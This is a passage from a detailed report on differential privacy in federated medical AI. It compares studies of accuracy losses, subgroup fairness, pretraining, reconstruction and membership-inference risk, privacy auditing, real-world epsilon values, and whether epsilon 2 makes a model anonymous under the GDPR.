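| Adnan and colleagues | Lung tissue slides, four source institutions | One slide | 2.90 (0.0001) | 82.3% accuracy; 74.1% on outside slides | 82.3%; 70.7% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Chest X-rays, 36 simulated clients | One image | 3 (varies by client, at most 0.01) | AUC 0.935 | 0.854 |
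| Haj Fares and Saad | Blood cell images, 10 simulated clients | Unclear | 6 (0.00019) | 98.76% accuracy | 97.78% |
| Makhanov and colleagues | Breast ultrasound, 8 simulated clients | One image | Inconsistent (0.00001) | 98.52% accuracy, normal or abnormal | Above 82% |
| Sadilek and colleagues | Heart-failure records, 299 simulated clients | One patient | 0.165 (0.00001) | AUC 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Tertulino | Hospital admissions, five care units | One training row | 1.19 to 9.12 (0.00001) | AUC-PR 0.255 | 0.215 |
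| Himanshu and Singh | Hospital admissions, 5 simulated clients | Unclear | 1.9, doubtful (not given) | 94.8% accuracy | 96.1% |

The next table adds results from the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, including some for models trained on centralized data. It covers stated epsilons from 1 to 3. One point means one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of AUC.

| Task | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Lung tissue slides | 0 to 3 |
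| Chest X-rays | 1 to 32 |
| MRI scans | 9 |
| Skin images | 26 |
| Tabular data and health records | 14 to 28 |
| Genetic variants | 9 |
| Sensor signals and other time series | 1 to 13 |

The rows for MRI, skin images and genetic variants each come from a single study. The range for chest X-rays is wide because it includes ResNet50 at an epsilon of 1. At the same epsilon, DenseNet121 lost 14 points on the same images. Tertulino's model lost only 0.1 points of AUC, but the row for health records leaves it out because three of its five clients had an epsilon of about 9.

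None of the federated experiments in the first table trained a model across separately run hospitals. Adnan and colleagues came closest by dividing slides by source, but they took them all from one public archive. Tertulino used care units from a single database, and the other researchers divided existing datasets among simulated clients. Makhanov and colleagues warn that dividing one dataset can't reproduce the differences between real hospitals in scanners, patients and how doctors label images. They also cite a working federation of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trains models to outline tumours. It protects the hospitals' updates with a trusted aggregation server and adds no noise, so its results can't show how much differential privacy reduces accuracy.

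## Who bears the loss, and what reduces it?

Average results can hide larger losses for small groups of patients. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one patient, and therefore from the few patients who share a rare condition. At the hospital with 10,000 patients that trains for 1,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 1.4, each patient is in about 20 batches. Over the whole run, one patient can therefore add at most about 20C to the summed gradients in any direction, where C is the clipping norm. The total noise in that direction has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 1.4C, or about 44C. Two patients with a rare disease can contribute at most about 40C, less than one standard deviation of the noise, while a hundred patients with a common disease can contribute up to about 2,000C.

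Clipping can make this worse. A patient whom the model classifies correctly produces a short gradient, while an unusual case that it gets wrong produces a long one. Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the two gradients have lengths of 0.5 and 10. Clipping reduces the unusual patient's influence on the model update from 20 times the ordinary patient's to twice.

Small hospitals have few patients with any given condition, and if each hospital protects its own records, they need a higher noise multiplier than large hospitals to reach the same epsilon.

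*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that DP-SGD can widen accuracy gaps between well-represented and under-represented groups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) cites a speech classifier for which training with differential privacy disproportionately harmed some age groups. But a small group doesn't always lose the most accuracy, because its cases may be easy to classify.

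### Chest X-rays by age, sex and diagnosis

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues studied this question using 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients from a German university hospital. They trained a model on 153,502 of the X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the right lung. The training was centralized rather than federated, and the privacy guarantee covered individual images rather than patients.

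The average AUC over the eight findings was 89.7% without noise. It fell to 87.4% at an epsilon of 7.89, 85.8% at 2.04 and 83.1% at 0.29, all with a delta of 0.000006. The table shows the results by sex and age.

| Group | Training images | AUC without noise | AUC at epsilon 2.04 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,659 | 89.46 | 85.52 | 3.94 |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.06 | 86.19 | 3.87 |
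| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.64 | 88.77 | 2.87 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 90.99 | 87.53 | 3.46 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.73 | 85.88 | 3.85 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.73 | 84.47 | 4.26 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.18 | 83.85 | 4.33 |

Women had about half as many images as men, but accuracy fell no more for women than for men. It fell least for patients under 30, who were by far the smallest group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients can hold the right position and rarely have several conditions at once.

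The researchers conclude that privacy training largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex. The table supports this for sex, but it shows a mild pattern of larger losses in older groups. Their fairness measure compares a group's accuracy with that of other patients. Patients in their seventies were 0.4 points behind without noise, and this gap widened to 2.8 points at an epsilon of 2.04. But for patients aged 80 and over, the gap narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.6.

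The difficulty of a diagnosis seemed to matter more than how common it was. At an epsilon of 7.89, the AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, but by only 1.6 for fluid around the right lung, although each finding appeared in 3,275 test images. Across the eight findings, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of images (0.06). Findings that the model recognised well without noise tended to lose less, with a correlation of 0.44. With only eight findings, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so the pattern is plausible but needs more evidence.

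The same study had less reassuring results on a smaller dataset of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, one per patient, used to detect pancreatic cancer. At an epsilon of 8, the AUC was 99.3%, close to the 99.7% without noise. At an epsilon of 2.04, the AUC fell by 1.5 points for men and 3.7 for women. Women made up 43% of the training set, so their number alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference is uncertain because the test set had only 127 women.

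### HIV risk in 13 cities

Federations of small sites can lose nearly all their predictive performance. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) used a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities, treating each city as a client. They trained private models on 1,427 participants to predict from questionnaire answers who would test positive for HIV. The cities averaged 110 participants each, and Bucharest had only 59.

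The researchers first chose noise levels that correspond to epsilons of 1 to 8 under a common rule of thumb. When they calculated the privacy loss for each city, the highest epsilon at each noise level was between 22.1 and 224.1, at a delta of 0.00001. Bucharest had the highest value because each of its participants had a 50% chance of being in any batch.

At those loose budgets, the private models had AUCs of 0.629 to 0.650, about as good as the 0.628 of a carefully tuned federated model without noise. With enough noise to protect every city properly, the AUC fell to 0.553 at an epsilon of 8, 0.524 at 4 and 0.515 at 2, which is barely better than random guessing. At an epsilon of 8, the model was no longer distinguishable from models that each city trained alone without noise. Across five training runs at an epsilon of 4, the share of HIV-positive participants that the model flagged varied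 by chance from 8% to 92%.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether noise shifted errors from some cities to others. Without noise, the model found 7% of the HIV-positive participants in Sofia and 54% in Brighton, a gap of 47 points. With noise, the largest gap between cities was 48 points. Among the nine cities with at least ten positive test participants, the gap grew from 36 to 47 points, but the uncertainty was too great to attribute this to the noise. The model with noise had an epsilon of 92.9, so these results don't show how errors would vary by city at an epsilon of 2.

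### Why the results differ

The groups in the two studies differed greatly in size. X-rays of patients under 30 made up only 2.8% of the German training set, but they still outnumbered the training participants in all 13 cities combined by three to one. All the X-rays also went into the same noisy sums, whereas each city had to hide its participants within its own small sum.

The X-ray model also had less to learn, because it started from parameters trained on 210,652 other chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that this pretraining seemed to help under-represented groups most. The HIV model started from random parameters, and its task was hard. Even the best conventional model with pooled data had an AUC of only 0.696.

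Similar reasons may explain why earlier studies found greater harm. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that the earlier studies they cite used standard computer vision benchmarks, and they attribute their own milder result to a large or high-quality dataset. They saw stronger effects on fairness only at very low epsilons.

The study can't rule out larger losses for patients with rare diseases, because even the least common of its eight findings appeared in 6.5% of the test images. A disease that affects one patient in 5,000 is closer to the two-patient example at the start of this section.

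### Pretraining

A model that already recognises ribs, lungs and hearts has less to learn from the private records, so it can reach a useful accuracy before the noise degrades training too much. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* measured this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets by training the same network from five starting points. The table gives the average AUC across the datasets, as a percentage.

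| Starting point | No noise | Epsilon up to 3 | Epsilon up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday images (ImageNet) | 84.6 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| Unlabelled everyday images (DINOv3) | 85.7 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Labelled chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with noise in pretraining | 84.4 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of labelled everyday images added 12.5 points at an epsilon of up to 3, but only 2.6 points without noise. The gain was largest for the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. At an epsilon of up to 1, it was 31 points for that dataset and 10 to 15 points for the other four. In differentially private training, pretraining on chest X-rays also gave the best results for the age and sex group on which the models performed worst.

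The epsilon and delta for the hospital's own records stay the same, but they don't cover the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining. Those X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a research database of real patients, and the study says treating such data as public is hard to defend. Adding noise during pretraining as well protects these patients but lowers performance by about 5 points. At both privacy budgets in the table, the model still performs better than one pretrained on everyday images.

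The study may have understated its privacy loss. The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest AUC on validation images and reported the epsilon accumulated up to that point. If training continued after that, the later steps influenced which version was kept, so the reported epsilon should include them.

### Fewer parameters and better settings

The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so a hospital can reduce it by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the network and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. For a layer with a million parameters, the small matrices might together have 16,000, which would make the total noise about one eighth as long. Clipping would still allow each patient the same maximum influence. The formal guarantee stays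 the same if engineers choose which parameters to train without looking at the private records.

The gain from using a smaller model depends on how much that model can learn. Rahman and colleagues compared their network of 9,857 parameters with a logistic regression of 52. At a noise multiplier of 0.8, the regression had an AUC of 0.663 and the network 0.650, a difference within the margin of error. At a multiplier of 2, the AUCs were 0.631 and 0.629. Noise had little effect on either model at the lower multiplier, so the comparison may understate the benefit at a stricter privacy budget.

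Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made a much larger difference. At the original rate, the private HIV model had an AUC of 0.534 with a multiplier of 0.8. A rate 40 times as high raised this to 0.650. At the new rate, clipping alone gave an AUC of 0.651, compared with 0.622 for the same training without clipping. Clipping can therefore help a model on average, even though it reduces the influence of unusual patients.

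*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that tuning settings sometimes eliminated the harm from DP-SGD but did not consistently improve fairness between groups. Group-robust optimisation gives more weight to groups on which the model performs badly, and it reduced disparities in some cases, according to research cited in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*.

Both methods can use private information outside the noisy training steps. Rahman and colleagues chose their learning rate on data from the training participants, and they acknowledge that their epsilon doesn't cover this choice. Their epsilon also omits the threshold for flagging someone and the class weights, which depend on how many participants in each city had HIV. A hospital would have to set such quantities using public data, or add noise to them and count the privacy loss toward its epsilon. The same applies to group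 weights based on how badly the model performs on private records.

### Larger batches and cohorts

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient, but with diminishing returns, because they also require a higher noise multiplier. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients keeps to 1,000 steps and an epsilon of about 2. By the Gaussian approximation, raising the expected batch size from 50 to 200 cuts the noise by almost half. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 cuts the noise by only another 11% and takes five times as much computation. The privacy guarantee stays the same as long as the privacy accountant uses the new sampling rate.

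Adding patients helps more. Rahman and colleagues calculated epsilon for clients of different sizes, keeping the noise multiplier at 0.8 and the number of rounds and passes the same. Epsilon fell from 92.9 with 59 participants to 20.4 with 1,000 and 5.2 with 10,000, so the privacy guarantee became stronger without any extra noise.

When the researchers regrouped the 13 cities into two large clients, the highest epsilon fell from 92.9 to 25.5, but the AUC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.611. In practice, cities would have to pool their records to form such clients, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Sharing the noise among clients under secure aggregation offers much of the same benefit without pooling records.

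### Normalisation layers

DP-SGD can't use batch normalisation, which mixes information from different patients. Group normalisation instead divides the values computed from a single image into groups and rescales each group by its own mean and spread, so each patient's gradient depends only on that patient's record.

The X-ray and HIV models both used group normalisation, but neither study measured whether it improved accuracy. Its main benefit is making the stated epsilon and delta valid. It uses no statistics from other patients, so it adds no privacy loss of its own.

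Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation may slightly reduce accuracy, even without noise. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, a master's dissertation by Tin Hoang, a model trained on pooled brain scans was 80.2% accurate with batch normalisation in the main experiments. The corresponding model in the privacy experiments, with group normalisation, was 78.6% accurate. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

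### Adaptive noise

Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so noise that does little harm early in training can overwhelm them later. Adaptive methods change the amount of noise during training. Hoang tested one on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, using 797 for training and validation and 100 for testing. The simulation was site-aware, assigning all the scans from each research site to a single client.

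Each client adds Gaussian noise to its parameters before it sends them to the server. The method, called adaptive local differential privacy, lets the epsilon for each round grow:

ε_t = ε_0 × (1/α)^(t − 1)

Here ε_0 is the first round's epsilon, t is the round number and α is between 0 and 1. Epsilon rises to a set maximum, and the noise shrinks as it rises. The method also reduces the noise, to as low as a tenth of the usual amount, in layers whose parameters vary little.

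With two clients and a starting epsilon of 2,000, accuracy was 80.4% with adaptive noise and 75.6% with fixed noise. With a starting epsilon of 100, accuracy fell to 60.8% and 55.2%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also fell with more clients, to 76.6% with four clients and a starting epsilon of 2,000.

None of these results comes close to an epsilon of 2. The starting value of 2,000 covers only the first of 100 rounds, and later rounds can have higher values. It also understates the epsilon for that round, because Hoang set the noise with the textbook Gaussian formula, which is valid only for an epsilon below 1. Under Balle and Wang's exact condition, the same noise gives an epsilon of about 87,000 for a single round.

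Fixed and adaptive noise also didn't offer equal privacy in this comparison, because the adaptive method adds less noise after the first round. The experiment shows that less noise improves accuracy, but it can't show that adaptive noise would be more accurate for the same total epsilon.

The adjustment for each layer also weakens privacy. It depends on parameters that a client has just trained on patient records, so removing one patient could change the amount of noise. Hoang's guarantee for each round does not account for this. A client could avoid the problem by calculating the adjustment from the previous round's shared model, provided that valid noise already protected that model.

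A schedule fixed before training avoids this problem. Aasoum, Jellouli and Amjad (2026), in *Enhanced Diabetes Detection via a Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework*, raised the noise multiplier from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 1.0, and added up the privacy loss with a Rényi accountant, which gives an ordinary epsilon and delta for the whole run. They report that their system kept 83% to 87% of its utility, compared with 68% to 73% for standard methods at similar budgets. The system includes other changes, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the schedule alone. For example, it gives more weight to clients with higher training quality. If a client calculates that quality from its records without noise, the weighting needs its own share of the privacy budget.

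### Metric privacy

Metric privacy replaces the usual guarantee with one that depends on how different two datasets are:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between datasets x and x′. Datasets that are close together must give nearly the same results, while distant ones may be easier to tell apart. Standard differential privacy sets the same limit for every patient, but with this distance-based limit, an unusual patient may change the dataset more and so receive weaker protection than a typical one.

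*Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning* (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to adjust noise at a trusted server. In each round, the server finds the largest distance between any two clients' models and divides the standard deviation of the noise by it. The formula therefore adds less noise when clients differ more, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

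The method was tested on 5,120 brain scans divided among four simulated clients, with six ways of combining the clients' models. When the clients had similar data, accuracy over the last five rounds was 0.5 to 4.0 points higher than with standard server noise. When they had different amounts of data, it was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher, but accuracy on the separate test set improved for only four of the six ways of combining models.

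Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee metric privacy, and they report no epsilon or delta for it. They say the comparison with standard noise isn't meant to be fair, because the amounts of noise differ. Both versions started from a noise multiplier of only 0.01. With four equally weighted clients, standard noise at that level gives a client-level epsilon of about 5,400 for one round at a delta of 0.00001.

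The researchers tested an attack in which one client tries to work out whether another is taking part, rather than proving a formal bound. By their measure, the adjusted noise protected clients about as well as standard noise in one experiment and better in another, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

For readers who need a formal guarantee, they recommend more noise and a standard privacy accountant. That would be enough if the noise multiplier were fixed, but with an adjusted multiplier, the accountant would also have to include the privacy loss from using the distance between clients, which the server calculates from their exact models.

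## Would a looser budget protect patients well enough?

Some researchers think that an epsilon near 2 provides more protection than patients need, because far looser budgets have stopped known attacks from recovering medical images. A looser budget may be enough if the only concern is that someone could recover a scan with today's methods. It is much harder to defend when a patient's presence in the training data is itself sensitive.

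### Recovering scans

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained models on three public datasets with epsilons from 1 to 10¹², all at a delta of 0.0000008. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers sorted by whether the patient needed immediate treatment. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model outlined the liver and any tumours. An epsilon of 10⁹ is useless as a guarantee, because the factor e^ε then has more than 400 million digits.

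The researchers considered three attackers, described more fully in an earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023).

- The worst-case attacker can interfere with training and already has the target image, so the attack only has to confirm a match.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image but has a method that either recovers it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened.
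- The realistic attacker is a dishonest server in a federation. It can change the model and the training settings but knows nothing about what the images show.

Ziller and colleagues calculated theoretical limits for the first two. For the third, they ran an attack and counted an image as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images look.

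The table gives their results. The scores for RadImageNet and HAM10000 are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0% for random guesses and 100% for perfect predictions. For MSD Liver, the scores measure how much the model's outlines of the liver and of tumours overlapped with the correct ones.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Recovered in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
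| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
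| MSD Liver | 1 | 42.8% liver, 1.0% tumour | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7%, 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.1%, 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 91.2%, 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 91.6%, 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the largest dataset, an epsilon of 8 lowered performance by three points, and even a worst-case attacker could recover at most 0.04% of the images. A federation with that much data has little reason to use a looser budget. The argument for large budgets rests on the small datasets. At an epsilon of 1, the skin model was only slightly better than guessing, and the liver model failed to find tumours even at 20. At 10⁹, neither model differed detectably from one trained without noise, though with only five training runs per setting, a small difference could have gone undetected.

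All the models started from random parameters. Pretraining on similar images greatly reduced the loss in the chest X-ray experiments at epsilon values up to 1, so a hospital with few scans may be able to pretrain instead of loosening its budget. Ziller and colleagues object that large public medical datasets are scarce and that pretraining on private ones could expose other patients.

Without noise, the dishonest server recovered nearly every image. Noise at an epsilon of 10⁹ stopped it, but with the weaker noise at 10¹⁵, the attack recovered 39% of the liver images with an error of 10% or less. The server had the unusual advantage of being able to make clients train on one image at a time, which any client could notice with a simple check. With the normal batch size of 3,328 for RadImageNet, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without noise.

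A rough calculation shows how so little noise can prevent an attacker from reconstructing an image yet still reveal whether a client used it. Suppose one image with 50,000 pixels determines a whole update, which the client clips to length C. The update spreads the image over 50,000 numbers, each about C/224 in size. At a noise multiplier of 0.054, the value for RadImageNet at an epsilon of 10¹², the noise in each number is about 12 times as large as the signal, so the attacker can't reconstruct the image. But an attacker who already has the image can check all 50,000 numbers at once against the pattern it should produce. In the direction of that pattern, the signal is C and the noise only 0.054C, so the attacker can be almost certain whether the client used the image.

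Ziller and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend smaller budgets where membership needs protection. They also warn that their results don't justify arbitrarily high budgets, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits. Their main conclusion is that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent.

### Loose noise or none

Ted reaches a similar view in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* through an invented example. Some hospitals want to publish a model that predicts how long patients will stay, but it works well only at an epsilon of 42. Better accounting might lower this to 21 without changing the model. A closer look might then show that the epsilon is 7 for a single visit and 2 for a single diagnosis, and that 75% of patients have only one visit. An epsilon of 21 would apply only to a small minority of patients.

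If the hospitals still find the risk uncomfortable, Ted asks what they would do instead. Organisations rarely publish nothing and usually fall back on improvised anonymisation, which puts no provable limit on the risk and has been repeatedly broken by attackers. Ted also notes that if someone finds a successful attack on a differentially private system, its owners can lower epsilon until the guarantee becomes meaningful again.

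This is a good argument for adding a little noise rather than none. It is a weaker argument for any particular epsilon, because lowering epsilon later protects only the patients in later models. Anyone who kept a copy of the first model can still try the new attack on it. Hospitals may also have options that Ted's example leaves out, such as keeping the model private or recruiting more sites so that the model stays accurate enough under a tighter budget.

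### The case for epsilon 13.4

In *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*, Tertulino and Alencar defend an epsilon of about 13.4 at a delta of 0.00001, a far smaller budget than 10⁹. They generated 30,000 artificial patient records, divided them among five simulated hospitals and trained a small network to predict cardiovascular risk from six facts, such as age and blood pressure. Their server used momentum, a running average of past updates in which the noise from different rounds partly cancels.

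The model's F1 was 0.84 without noise, 0.81 at an epsilon of 80.5, 0.78 at 13.4 and 0.65 at 6.6. Momentum helped, since ordinary federated averaging reached only 0.72 at 13.4. The steep fall between 13.4 and 6.6 is the best evidence for choosing a looser budget, but it comes from artificial patients whose risk labels follow fixed rules, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140. The fall could be larger or smaller for real patients, whose diagnoses are less tidy.

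They also state that budgets below 1 typically reduce complex risk models to guessing, but the lowest epsilon they tested was 6.6. They ran no attacks to test their claim that a budget of 10 to 15 prevents reconstruction.

The figure of 13.4 also assumes that every hospital has about 6,000 patients, but the simulated hospitals had between 1,270 and 13,130. With the same noise and number of passes, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of about 7 for the largest hospital and about 32 for the smallest, a geriatric centre. Tertulino and Alencar classify any epsilon above 20 as weak and vulnerable to membership inference.

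### Epsilon at Apple and the US census

Tertulino and Alencar use two poor comparisons to argue that budgets like theirs are normal: an epsilon of about 8 for Apple's iOS keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 US census.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a system that counts popular emojis, new words and troublesome websites among users who opt in. Each phone adds noise to a single event, such as typing one emoji, before sending it. Apple gives an epsilon of 4 per event for emojis and for websites that drain resources. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted converts Apple's settings into daily totals of 16 for new keyboard words, 8 for search suggestions and 4 for emojis. The keyboard figure of 8 might be the budget for one word if a phone sends two a day, but it isn't the limit for a person.

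Daily privacy losses also add up. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined the software on Apple's computers and found an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item sent. In one day, a computer could send one emoji and one search at an epsilon of 1 each, two new words at 2 each and ten app links at 1 each, for a total of 16. Apple renewed this allowance every day, so by simple addition a user's total could reach 480 after 30 days.

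Noise added on each phone protects data differently than noise added to a hospital's sum. Google collects new words from phones with a local epsilon of 10 per word. According to Ted, this corresponds to an epsilon of 0.32, at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, for someone who sees only the combined result, because the noise from many phones hides each contribution. A high local epsilon therefore doesn't justify an equally high epsilon for a finished medical model.

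The census figure matches the US Census Bureau's announcement, *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021). The bureau's *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance Handbook* gives 17.41, but the noise settings it lists work out to about 17.2, so 17.41 probably has two digits swapped.

That budget covers only the voting-district tables. The bureau raised it from 12.2 to 19.61 after users asked for more accurate counts, including for tribal areas and ethnic groups. It later released other tables with their own budgets. Combining the noise settings that Ted lists for six census releases gives an epsilon of about 104 at a delta of 0.00001, though the figure would be lower if the bureau's convention were to remove a record instead of replacing it.

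In a 2021 report carried by the broadcaster WCNC, the demographer Steven Ruggles said the bureau's final epsilon was too high to offer much privacy. He added that "the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless".

Some examples on Ted's list are closer to medical training. Google trains its next-word prediction models by federated learning, and Israel's Ministry of Health published artificial records based on real births.

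| System | Result | Unit of privacy | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new words | Counts, with noise added on each phone | One user's data for a day | 16 |
| Microsoft, policy for machine learning | Trained models | One user's data over six months | 4 |
| Google, next-word prediction | Federated models | Not listed | 0.69 to 10.61 |
| Israel's Ministry of Health | Artificial birth records | One birth of a single baby | 9.98 |
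| US census, redistricting | Tables of counts | One person | 17.14 |
| Tertulino and Alencar | Federated risk model | One training record | 13.4 |

These values show what organisations were willing to accept, often for data much less sensitive than a diagnosis. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that epsilons span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. A hospital can therefore find a precedent for almost any budget.

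### Membership and the most exposed patients

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis to someone who already has the patient's record. An insurer or another hospital may have a copy of someone's scan without knowing all of that person's diagnoses, and membership in an HIV-only training set would reveal that the person has HIV. This weakens the argument of Ziller and colleagues, who consider membership inference to be of very little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the record.

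For Gaussian noise at a delta of 0.00001, an epsilon of 13.4 corresponds to a μ of about 2.5. Suppose an attacker has the scans of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker could correctly flag up to 58 of the 100 but would also flag 99 people who were not in the data, so 37% of the flags would be correct. At an epsilon of 2, the attacker could correctly flag only three or four of the 100, and about 3% of the flags would be correct.

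Average success rates can hide this danger. In a test on 10,000 patients, half of them in the training data, an attack could correctly identify whether each of 100 unusual patients was in the training data and guess at random for the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 50.5%, which looks harmless even though those 100 patients have no protection. Researchers can detect such cases by reporting how many training-data patients an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

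The 80% similarity threshold for recovered images has a related weakness, because a blurred reconstruction could fall below it and still show an implant or a missing kidney.

### Privacy auditing

A privacy accountant gives an upper limit on leakage, and an attack gives a lower one. Privacy auditing compares the two. The auditor trains a model many times with a chosen record and many times without it, then tries to tell the two groups of models apart. The definition of differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this, so a given success rate requires at least a certain epsilon:

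ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, then flags 150 of the first group and 10 of the second. The formula gives ln(0.15 / 0.01), or 2.7. But both rates are estimates. At 95% confidence, the auditor can claim only that the true rate is at least 12.8% with the record and at most 1.8% without it, which gives a lower limit of about 1.9.

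If the hospital had claimed an epsilon of 1, this audit would show that the claim was false. The software might have a bug, or the engineers might have shuffled the records but used the formula for Poisson sampling. A claim of 2 would be consistent with the audit, and the small gap between 1.9 and 2 would suggest that the accountant's figure was close to the real leakage. When the gap is wide, the auditor can't tell whether the accountant's figure was too high or the attack was too weak.

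Audits are least informative for loose budgets. Even if the auditor classified all 2,000 models correctly, the lower limit on epsilon would be only about 5.6, because zero false positives among the 1,000 models trained without the record can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.37%. To demonstrate an epsilon of 13.4 this way, an auditor would need to train about 2.4 million models without the record. Planting many test records in one run saves computation, but the number of records then limits the epsilon that the audit can demonstrate.

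In the image experiments, the realistic attack recovered no images from MSD Liver at an epsilon of 20, while the worst-case limit was 74%. At an epsilon of 10⁹, the attack still recovered none, but the limit was 100%, so it guaranteed no protection. The two limits also apply to different attackers, and a hospital has to decide which one it faces.

The X-ray matching test by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues can't serve as an audit because it used patients whom the privacy guarantee didn't cover. The brain-scan test by Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues can't serve as one either, because it had no stated epsilon to check.

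Attack tests can still help an organisation choose its settings. Ted reports that the Census Bureau and LinkedIn both used them this way, but says they are hard to do well and usually need experts.

### What counts as "strong" privacy?

Researchers disagree about which epsilon values count as strong privacy. Tertulino and Alencar associate "strong" guarantees with an epsilon below 1 in one passage and below 10 in another. Their scale puts 6.6 in the "moderate" range, but they label the same value "high privacy" in their results. Ziller and colleagues call budgets from 8 to 32 "medium" and note that others consider them meaningless. Tang and colleagues judged Apple's budget of 16 per day higher than theorists typically accept, and Ted thinks values above 5 don't look good. An epsilon of 2 is therefore strong by one of these standards and only moderate by another.

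## Can epsilon 2 make a model anonymous under the GDPR?

An epsilon of 2 per patient can be strong evidence that a model is anonymous under the GDPR, but it isn't enough on its own. The legal test also depends on who can get hold of the model, what else they know and whether they could act on what they learn about a patient.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a hospital could publish an anonymous model or give it to a company without needing a legal basis for sharing personal data. If the model still contains personal data, organisations that use it may have duties towards the patients in the training set. Either way, the GDPR covers the training itself, and a new patient's X-ray is still personal data when a doctor feeds it into the model.

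### Personal data and anonymous data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a living person whom someone has identified or could identify. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Under the same recital, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here a hospital) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

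The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has interpreted these provisions in two documents. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers AI models, and its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cover anonymisation in general.

In the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name: if only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. Totals and averages can also relate to a person if some technique can extract information about that person from them.

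The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. It may be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is illegal. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal ban, and even a legal ban carries little weight if there is evidence that people would ignore it.

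### EDPS v SRB

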